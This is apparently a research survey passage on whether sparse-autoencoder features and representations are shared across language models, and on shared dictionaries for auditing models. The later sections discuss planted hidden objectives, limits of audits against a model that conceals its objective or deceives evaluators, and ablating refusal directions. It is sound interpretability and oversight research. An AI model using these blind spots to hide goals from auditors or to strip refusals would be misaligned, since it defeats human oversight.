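Features that don't recur individually across runs may still lie in a subspace that does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace that best covers one run's unstable features covers those of other runs nearly as well. To show how this can happen, they constructed 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had learned different axes within the same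 plane, much like the rotated dictionaries in the first section's example.

In GPT-2, though, the shared region is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's dimension. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance.

### Does more data settle the dictionary?

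Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that the SAEs did not disagree only because they had seen too little data.

The type of SAE made a bigger difference. Their main SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. When they used the older kind, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, fewer than 1% of features were unstable and up to 81% were stable. Reconstruction was worse, with 83% to 86% of the variance explained instead of 89%. So a researcher can raise the share of stable features from about half to about four-fifths without changing the network.

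Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested smaller amounts of data. They trained SAEs on up to 50 million tokens and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. For the model Gemma-2-2B, they found these shares of features in common with the reference:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK) | Penalty-based SAE |
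|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the reconstructions were generally very close to the reference SAE's, but most features still didn't match. So a good reconstruction score doesn't mean that a dictionary's features have settled.

These runs differ in their data, but not deliberately in their seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with independent seeds might match less well than the table suggests.

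Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, two SAEs will converge on the same features if training finds the best dictionary and only one dictionary is best. If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns. This is consistent with the 8% plateau in GPT-2.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that a small dictionary will then recover the most common features and a larger one will add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 directions. When they trained SAEs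 on different collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, an older way to find directions in data, matched at a median rate of 1%.

This can be true even though Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Two large dictionaries may share the common features but differ in which of the many rare ones they include. The shared fraction would then fall as dictionaries grow, even if both still contained all the common features. If so, an auditor could fairly safely expect to find common features again but could not count on finding rare ones.

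### How to tell the tool from the network

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on network A and one on network B, and finds that 40% of the features match. If two SAEs trained on network A also match each other at only 40%, the result is no evidence that the networks differ. If those two match at 90%, the lower match between networks probably is evidence that they differ.

An average can't settle the matter for a particular feature, but a repeated experiment could. The researcher would train, say, 20 SAEs on each network, all with different seeds, and look for each feature of the first SAE in the other 39. The networks have different coordinates, so the matching would have to compare when features fire instead of which way they point. Three invented results show what the counts could mean:

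| Found in A's other 19 dictionaries | Found in B's 20 dictionaries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | Both networks have the feature |
| 19 | 0 | The networks differ |
| 2 | 2 | The SAEs are unstable, and the question stays open |

The second row needs one more test, because network B might hold the same information in a form that its SAEs divide up differently. The researcher could fit a linear map from B's activations to the strength of A's feature and test it on new text. If the map predicts the strength well, B has the information but not the feature. If it fails, B may lack the information or store it in a way that a linear map can't recover.

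The experiment takes a lot of compute because it needs dozens of SAEs, and a fair test of training itself would also need several copies of each network. The studies that compare different networks have mostly used controls that take less compute.

### Neurons that recur

Before SAEs were common, researchers compared individual neurons. Li and colleagues did this with image models in 2015, matching neurons across networks by correlation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2, in two sizes, trained from different random seeds.

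The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck alone, so they needed a control. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of those neurons, which contain much the same information but along arbitrary axes. Then they subtracted the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a real neuron:

excess = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

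The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. About 1% of neurons qualified in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304), and about 4% in the small one. The researchers could only speculate about why the percentages differed.

The few universal neurons were unusually easy to understand. One fired when the previous token contained a comma, one fired in medical text, and one lowered the probability that the next token would be a year between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a close counterpart in one other copy usually had one in all of them, so the matches were not due to chance.

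Although the copies shared a design and training data, the 1% to 4% figure is weaker evidence against universality than it looks. Two copies could share a direction that runs across many neurons without sharing a single neuron. The study does show that a catalogue of neurons would be nearly useless for a new model, which is one reason researchers moved on to SAE features.

### From a transformer to Mamba

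Wang and colleagues did that and included a control for the SAE. The three comparisons in the first section's table change the SAE's seed, then Pythia's seed, and then the architecture. Together they are a small version of the experiment described above, with one repetition at each step instead of many.

SAE features matched between the two models much better than neurons did. Over 55% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7. For neurons, the average best correlation was only 0.291, and fewer than 15% exceeded 0.4. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

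To isolate the effect of the architecture, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia feature's best correlation with any Mamba feature and subtracted its best correlation with any feature in the retrained Pythia. The difference was between -0.05 and 0.05 for more than 60% of features. So for most features, replacing the transformer with Mamba lowers the best correlation little more than retraining the transformer does. They take this as evidence that these features survive a change of architecture, but a small difference isn't enough to establish that, because a feature with a best correlation of only 0.3 in both models also has a difference of zero.

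The features that matched most closely were mostly simple. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, rate the complexity of each feature from 1 to 4. Those with correlations near 1 mostly fired on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark, while more complex ones usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In one pair with a lower correlation, the Pythia feature fired on kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, and the Mamba feature fired on long words to do with books, videos and events.

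A middling correlation score for a complex feature may mean that the networks learned somewhat different concepts, or that they learned the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Because correlation can't distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature as belonging to only one architecture. They warn that other methods for comparing models may report false differences for the same reason. This uncertainty is greatest for the features that auditors most want to reuse, such as those for deception and awareness of being tested, because these concepts are complex.

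The two models used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, a public collection called the Pile. The comparison is therefore a good test of a change in architecture, but it doesn't test the change in training data that usually comes with a new commercial model.

Wang and colleagues also compared the induction circuit, which helps language models continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the model raises the probability of "Dalloway". In transformers, the circuit uses two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The first head stores at "Dalloway" the fact that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the second head uses that stored information to find "Dalloway" and copy it.

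Mamba has no attention heads. It carries a running state from token to token and uses a small convolution, a filter that mixes each token with the few before it. To find the circuit, the researchers ran Mamba on a sequence of the form A, B, …, A and on a version with a different B. They copied internal values from the second run into the first, one component at a time, and measured how much this worsened the prediction of B. Replacing the state in layer 17 had the largest effect. The convolution in that layer combines A with B, the state carries the combination forward, and the model retrieves it at the second A.

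The transformer and Mamba both link a token, B, with its predecessor, store the link and look it up later. They do this with different parts and different timing. Mamba writes the link into its state one token after B, for reasons the researchers don't know. The shared steps are good evidence for a shared algorithm, though the researchers compared the circuits by hand and have no measure of their similarity. An auditor who knew the transformer's circuit would know what to look for in Mamba, but couldn't look for it in attention heads because Mamba has none.

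### Comparing whole feature spaces

Features could also keep the same relations to one another across models, even if each feature differs somewhat. "Monday" might lie close to "Tuesday" and far from "anger" in every model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* by pairing features across models and then comparing how the paired features are arranged in each.

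They first matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activity correlated best with it. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or other tokens without a clear concept, and pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common. For the main results, they also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. Then they applied two scores to the directions of the remaining features, neither of which depends on how the spaces are rotated:

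- SVCCA looks for axes in the two spaces along which the paired features line up in the same way, and averages the correlations along them.
- RSA lists the distance between every two features in one model, does the same for their partners in the other, and correlates the lists by rank.

Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the pairs were shuffled as a control. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance. The high SVCCA indicates that the models share axes of variation, but an RSA of 0.195 means that the order of the distances agrees only weakly.

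Groups of related features gave similar results. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Between two generations of Gemma, 21 country features scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These scores describe only a selected part of each dictionary, because Lan and colleagues filtered out many feature pairs after finding that bad pairs lowered the scores. The filters typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Shuffling showed that the pairing matters among the remaining features, but did not test the removed ones. Every comparison also used models with the same tokenizer, usually from the same family.

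### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim about shared geometry, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They argued that a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are both products of the same world, and that fewer representations will suit a model as it has to solve more tasks. The hypothesis appeals to safety teams because, if it holds, stronger models will be more alike and old findings will become easier to reuse.

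Huh and colleagues' main evidence was a nearest-neighbour score. They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they found the ten closest images according to the vision model and the ten closest captions according to the language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. With k neighbours and n items, the score is

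score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k

where Nᵢ is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours. If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption have three neighbours in common out of ten, that item scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers, kept the highest, and found that it rose with the ability of the language model.

The absolute numbers are low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and got 0.135, or fewer than 1.5 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

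The score also tests only part of the hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score checks which items are neighbours but ignores how far away they are, while the hypothesis in its idealised form implies that the distances agree too. Huh and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. They found "a very weak trend of alignment", even among models trained on the same kind of data (quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026).

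### What survives better controls

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike when they aren't. With a fixed number of items, longer activation vectors raise the CKA similarity score even for unrelated data. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, the vectors had up to eight times as many entries as there were items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score among those pairs is higher by chance.

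The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

corrected score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

With τ at 0.25, the correction would shrink a raw score of 0.30 to 0.07. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

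Koepke and colleagues argue that even this is too generous. Ten neighbours is about 1% of 1,024 items. In a collection that small, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree simply because there are no closer matches. They kept the 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they increased the number of neighbours to 150,000, or 1% of the collection, the score remained stable. The vision and language models agree about broad categories, but not about which pictures within a category are most alike.

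A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but identical representations would score 1 however large the collection. The upward trend has also weakened. Among recent language models, those with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer match DINOv2 more closely, although part of the trend continues on two older language benchmarks.

The two critiques also don't fully agree. Gröger and colleagues describe the surviving agreement as local, while Koepke and colleagues describe it as coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that lost their trend differ from those that kept it both in using a larger scale and in what they compare. The cause of the contrast is therefore still unclear.

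Most of the negative results compare vision models with language models. Safety teams usually want to move a tool from one language model to another, and the evidence for similarity there is better. When Koepke and colleagues compared two models trained on the same kind of data, such as OpenLLaMA-3B and its 13B version, scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even in the larger collections. Another test used six language models from different families to process long descriptions of photographs. Within each category of object, the similarities between descriptions ranked in nearly the same order across models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some of this agreement may come from the wording, since descriptions that use the same words will be close together in any competent model. The test also used descriptions of objects, and the way models represent honesty could be less consistent.

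### Which universality, and between which models

The best-supported claim changes with the distance between the models:

| What differs | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The random seed or the architecture, with the same training text | Partial universality for features, with simple ones matching best. Weak universality for the induction circuit |
| The size or generation, within one family | Weak universality, in a selected part of each dictionary |
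| The family, both being language models | Weak universality, from whole-layer comparisons on descriptions of objects |
| The kind of data, images or text | Weak universality for broad categories only |

No result in the table shows strong universality, but the SAE studies don't refute it either. Two SAEs trained on the same network shared only 30% or 42% of their features, so a similar figure for two different networks can't show whether the networks learned different features. Penalty-based SAEs are more consistent and would make a fairer test, though they reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately.

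The evidence is thinnest for the case that matters most to a safety team, a new frontier model with different training data, a different size and perhaps a different developer. The studies that matched individual features used small models with shared training text, and the comparisons across model families covered whole layers rather than individual features. None measured whether a feature for deception, or for awareness of being tested, recurs across models. The results give a team some reason to expect that a map between two language models' activation spaces will preserve broad structure, but they don't justify copying the label "deception" from a feature in an old model to its match in a new one without testing what the new feature does.

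## Can one feature dictionary serve many models?

Matching two dictionaries feature by feature is an unreliable way to reuse labels, because many features differ even between two SAEs trained on the same network. A safety team could avoid the matching by keeping a single dictionary and making every new model use it. This should be easiest when each new model starts from the previous one's weights.

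### From a base model to its chat version

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, took SAEs trained on base models and ran them unchanged on the chat versions. They replaced the activations at a middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting the next token. The usual score is

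loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal prediction error, L_SAE is the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ is the error when zeros replace them. On Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE recovered 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. Most SAEs look better on this score than they should, because setting a whole layer to zero ruins the model's predictions. The gap in explained variance is wider, with 61% for the base model's SAE and 69% for the chat model's.

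These figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at start-of-text markers and line breaks. The base SAE reconstructed those very badly. Training it on 5 million more tokens, using the chat model's activations, fixed the problem, whereas training a new SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

The exception was the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base SAE recovered only about 25% of the chat model's loss and its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount. So a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will transfer, though a quick test can detect a failure this large.

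*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in six newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

However, features can change what they do even when reconstruction remains good. The researchers compared which features were active in each model on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the same directions remain useful but become active in different contexts. Written descriptions of features usually record the kinds of text that activate them, so a description can become outdated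 after fine-tuning even if the direction is still useful.

Galichin and colleagues used one dictionary to study refusal, a behavior that matters for safety, in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in each model, and only five features were on both lists. When they removed a direction built from the chat list from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base list lowered it only to about 70%. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the researchers read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break. Even so, an auditor who chose refusal features by studying the base model would probably have missed most of the ones that mattered in the chat model, although the dictionary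 contained them.

### One dictionary trained on two models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is an SAE that learns one dictionary from the activations of two models at once, typically a base model and its chat version:

h_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ,chat

The strength fⱼ(x) depends on both models' activations and is the same in both equations, but each model has its own direction for the feature. Entry 500 therefore refers to one concept in both models, even if its directions in their activation spaces are unrelated. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers then call the feature chat-only and treat it as a possible product of fine-tuning.

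Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many chat-only features are present in both models. The fault is in the original sparsity penalty, which adds the following cost for each feature:

λ · fⱼ(x) · (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

One artefact, complete shrinkage, occurs when the base model uses a concept only weakly. In an invented example, a feature has strength 1, the penalty weight λ is 0.4, and the base model's true direction has length 0.15. Keeping that direction adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the loss, while dropping it adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 in reconstruction error. Training therefore sets the direction to zero, and the concept looks absent from the base model.

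The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that both models use equally. If both directions have length 1, a single shared feature of strength 1 adds a penalty of λ·(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same total, λ + λ. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, training can split one concept into a chat-only entry and a base-only entry. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

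They trained a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 apparently chat-only features. For each one, they measured how well its chat direction, suitably rescaled, could account for the base model's activations. By this test, most were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their directions' lengths. Duplicating a shared feature uses up two of those places instead of one, so the limit discourages duplication. By the same test, most of this crosscoder's chat-only features were specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse.

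The choice of SAE also affects conclusions about universality. Penalty-based SAEs gave more repeatable dictionaries than TopK SAEs in the seed experiments, but the same kind of penalty produces false differences between models in crosscoders, so a researcher can't fix both problems by choosing one type.

A standard crosscoder needs activations from both models whenever it runs, and adding a third model means retraining it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried a lighter approach in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitting an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) between models of different sizes and using it to transfer an SAE's weights. Each pair of models still needs its own map. Three designs from 2026 are meant to let a fixed set of features work for a new model by fitting only the parts specific to that model.

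### SharedSAE: four models, one list of features

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on four base models of roughly one billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Like a crosscoder, SharedSAE has common entries and a separate direction for each model. Training has four steps:

1. The four models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut each text into short stretches that end at a token boundary in all four. They record every model's activation xₘ at the end of each stretch.
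2. Each model has its own encoder, which computes a strength for every feature: aₘ = ReLU(Wₘ·(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ).
3. The 128 features with the highest totals in Σₘ aₘ/‖aₘ‖ stay active for all four models. Dividing by ‖aₘ‖ matters because typical activation sizes differ up to a thousandfold, and the largest model activations would otherwise determine the choice. In half of the training steps, the strengths from one randomly chosen model determine it instead.
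4. Each model's decoder rebuilds its activation from the active strengths: x̂ₘ = Vₘ·aₘ + bₘ. It also has to rebuild that activation from each other model's strengths, after rescaling them.

The main training objective is to minimise

average error from a model's own strengths + average error from the other models' strengths

Because of the random choice in step 3, a team can run the trained dictionary on one model without the other three. Used this way, SharedSAE explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately on each model. The headline figure of 96.6% of explained variance retained comes from this comparison.

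The features also activate consistently across models. When each model's encoder selects its 128 features independently, an average of 59 are the same in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. For a typical feature, the correlation between its activation strengths in two models is 0.79. Matching features between separately trained SAEs gives about 0.43 when the SAEs are trained on different models and 0.77 when they are trained on the same model. The shared dictionary's features therefore correlate across models about as closely as features matched between two SAEs trained on the same model.

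To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything already trained and train a new encoder and decoder for the features that the original models select. When they held out each of the four models in turn and added it this way, the new encoder and decoder explained 97% to 98% as much variance as the model's own dedicated SAE. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its standard attention with a different mechanism, and slightly over 100% for a chat version of Llama and a model from another developer, Tencent. The held-out and Qwen3.5 runs each took about an hour or less on one GPU.

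### The Universal Activation Bus: one pair of adapters per model

A dictionary is only one of the tools that a team might want to reuse. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, propose a common activation space for many tools, which they call the Universal Activation Bus. Its points are ordinary dense vectors with 3,072 entries, and a team can train probes or SAEs directly on them. An encoder takes model m's activation h into the space, and a decoder takes a point z back out:

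z = Eₘ(h) = Φ_in(Aₘ·Nₘ(h))

h̃ = Dₘ(z) = Nₘ⁻¹(Bₘ·Φ_out(z))

Nₘ rescales the model's activations so that all directions vary by about the same amount. Aₘ and Bₘ are the model's own adapter matrices, and Φ_in and Φ_out are small networks shared by all models. To translate an activation h from model m into model n's space, a team computes Dₙ(Eₘ(h)). The team therefore needs one pair of adapters for each model instead of one map for every pair of models.

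Training combines three aims: rebuilding each model's activation from its own point, rebuilding it from the other models' points, and placing the same text close together in the space while keeping different texts apart. Kim and colleagues trained the Bus on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and then froze it. To add a new model u, they fit only its adapters, using anchor texts:

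loss = error in rebuilding hᵤ + ‖Eᵤ(hᵤ) − c‖²

where c is the average of the four original models' points for the same text. They added OLMo-2-7B this way with 100,000 text positions, although 10,000 worked nearly as well.

Next, they trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four original models together, then ran each probe unchanged on OLMo. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shared probes averaged 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. Probes fitted separately to each original model averaged 0.963, so sharing probes did not measurably lower the score on those models.

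This is a good result for probe reuse, but some of the tasks were easy. In four of the nine, the positive and negative examples came from different datasets. The toxicity probe, for instance, had to separate online comments from news articles, which it could do by recognising the type of text. OLMo scored at least 0.98 on all four. On bias, where both sets of examples came from one dataset, OLMo scored 0.853, compared with 0.956 to 0.988 for the original models. Kim and colleagues don't report results for probes fitted to OLMo's own activations, so it is unclear how much of that drop comes from the transfer.

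Kim and colleagues also trained one SAE on the common space, with 32 active features for each text position. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of the 32, and pairs that included OLMo shared no fewer. But the shared SAE reconstructed activations less accurately than a dedicated one. Replacing the model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised OLMo's prediction error by 0.398, about three times the 0.128 from an SAE trained on OLMo itself. They describe this as retaining 93.8% of the dedicated SAE's usefulness, but they count a model with a whole layer set to zero as 0%, the same flattering baseline as before.

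In another test, a good average hid a failure on one task. The researchers translated activations into the space of Qwen2.5-7B and described them with a natural language autoencoder built for that model. From these descriptions, a text classifier correctly identified which of the nine tasks an input came from 85% of the time for OLMo, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. Almost all of the loss was in sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of OLMo's examples. The shared sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.968 on OLMo, so the information had reached the common space and was then lost in the translation or the description.

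Wide models fit the Bus less well, mostly, it seems, because the Bus has only 3,072 dimensions. After the rescaling, all of a model's directions have about the same variance, so a linear adapter from the Bus can restore at most about 3,072/d of the variance in a model with d dimensions. That limit is 0.75 for OLMo, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 0.60 for Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120. Kim and colleagues measured 0.73 and 0.59, so the losses aren't evidence that these models have unusual features. But the Bus's width is fixed once it is frozen, and a frontier model would probably be much wider.

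### The reference atlas: reading a model through a panel

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, designed their shared dictionary specifically for audits. They call the method Reference Feature Atlas Audit. It starts with a panel of models that researchers have already studied, and learns one dictionary, the atlas, from all of them together:

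z_A(x) = BatchTopK(E(h₁(x), …, hₖ(x)))

ĥᵢ(x) = Dᵢ·z_A(x)

The encoder E combines the panel's activations into one list of strengths, z_A, and each panel model has a decoder Dᵢ. To attach a new model, the target, the auditor runs the panel and the target on the same neutral text and fits a single matrix D* that predicts the target's activations from the panel's strengths:

ĥ*(x) = D*·z_A(x)

The formula for z_A doesn't include the target's activations, so two different targets would get the same strengths for the same text. For example, if the text is a request for a phishing email, the panel's activations switch on the atlas entry for deceptive requests, and that entry will be active in the audit however the target represents the request. Only D* depends on the target, and it is the same for every text. The shared channel therefore shows what the panel's activations predict about the target,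 not which features the target itself has activated.

Wu and Che allow for this by counting an active entry as evidence about the target only if the entry's direction in D* is strong, its activity lines up with the behaviour under audit, or intervening on it changes the target's output. Some directions pass the intervention test. Adding the target's directions for ten refusal entries raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% on Mistral and from 74% to 98% on Qwen, without causing refusals of harmless requests.

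The experiments used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Wu and Che trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen2.5, then attached the missing model to each. The numbers below are the fraction of variance that the atlas leaves unexplained:

| Model | In the panel | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 | 0.31 to 0.41 | not tested |

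Wu and Che interpret the rise for held-out models as measuring how much of the target the panel doesn't cover. Some of the rise may instead come from giving the target no encoder. When Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma to their own frozen dictionary, it reached 80% of its dedicated SAE's explained variance with only a new decoder and 98% with a new encoder as well. Their models were smaller and their dictionary was different, but the comparison suggests that a good part of what an atlas misses could be ordinary shared features that the panel's activations don't predict precisely enough.

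### Turning the mismatch into a signal

Whatever the atlas fails to predict is the residual,

r(x) = h*(x) − D*·z_A(x)

and Wu and Che train a second, smaller SAE on it. A feature that the target has in common with the panel should mostly cancel out in the subtraction, and a feature of its own should remain. This design makes use of partial universality. If models had nothing in common, the residual would contain the whole target and would be no easier to search than the original activations. If models shared everything, the residual would contain only noise. In between, a failure of universality points the auditor towards what is unusual about the target.

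To test this, the researchers trained three odd habits into both Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They fitted D* on neutral text so it would not absorb the habits, trained the residual SAE on answers with and without them, and ranked its features by how much more active they were in the answers with the habit. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds per model). Suppressing the top six features while the model wrote reduced the habits from 100% of relevant answers to none.

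For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on the altered Mistral models. The best feature related to the objective ranked 12th on average with the ordinary SAE and 9th with the crosscoder. The residual method did better, though an auditor who read the top 20 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three. The training data also differed between methods. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder used 400 million tokens, while the residual SAE used a few hundred transcripts in which the habit was prominent. Training an ordinary SAE on those same transcripts would show how much the subtraction contributed.

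A larger limitation is that the altered models expressed these objectives in every relevant answer, where anyone who read the transcripts would have noticed them. The auditor also already knew which answers to compare. The test shows that the residual can isolate the internal cause of a known behaviour, but if a model concealed its objective, the auditor would have no such pair of transcripts to start from.

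In unaltered Qwen2.5, the residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing them reduced refusals on one set of political questions from 100% to 64% and law-and-order framing on another from 100% to 42%, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che stress that this is a finding about Qwen relative to four particular models. If the panel had included models trained more like Qwen, these features might have been absorbed into the atlas and looked normal. Likewise, if every panel model had learned to deceive its evaluators in the same way, that feature would be in the atlas instead of the residual.

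### What a shared dictionary proves

SharedSAE's training directly rewards agreement between models, so agreement afterwards is weaker evidence of universality than it would be between independent dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues measured this effect in an earlier configuration by removing the requirement to rebuild each model from the others' feature strengths. The typical correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the share of variance in one model's strengths explained by another's fell from 60% to 4%.

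Training alone can't produce this agreement, though. In normal use, Llama's encoder receives only Llama's activations, so if the strengths it computes track Gemma's on new text, Llama's activations must contain the relevant information in a form that a nearly linear readout can find. The agreement also held on Wikipedia articles, a source not used to train the dictionary. This supports weak universality but doesn't show that each model has the same individual features, because an encoder entry works much like a probe, which can succeed on a layer that has no corresponding feature.

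Interventions provide some further evidence. Pushing activations along a shared feature for a topic, such as geological layers, moved all four models towards that topic. No feature for a single word or citation year did this in any model. In a larger set of features, the 30 tokens that a typical feature promoted most had an overlap score of only 0.19 between two models. Complete agreement would score 1, and mismatched features scored 0. The models therefore use some shared features in related ways, but far from identically.

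The training also discourages features that only one model has, because it favors entries that help reconstruct all four. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 single-model entries among the 32,768, but that count is weak evidence of how many single-model features exist. Such features are more likely to be in the variance that SharedSAE leaves out.

The evidence on labels covers a small part of the dictionary. The researchers had a language model describe 100 sampled features, then scored each description, up to a maximum of 1, for how specific and unambiguous it was. They studied transfer only for features whose description scored at least 0.9 in at least one model, about 17% of the total. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models. Dedicated SAEs had even fewer clear descriptions, so sharing the dictionary did not cause the shortage, but these results don't show that the labels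 on the other 83% can be reused. In a separate check, 88 of 90 features received the same label from all four models. The researchers had picked most of those features because they were widely used and well correlated across models, so they were the most likely to agree.

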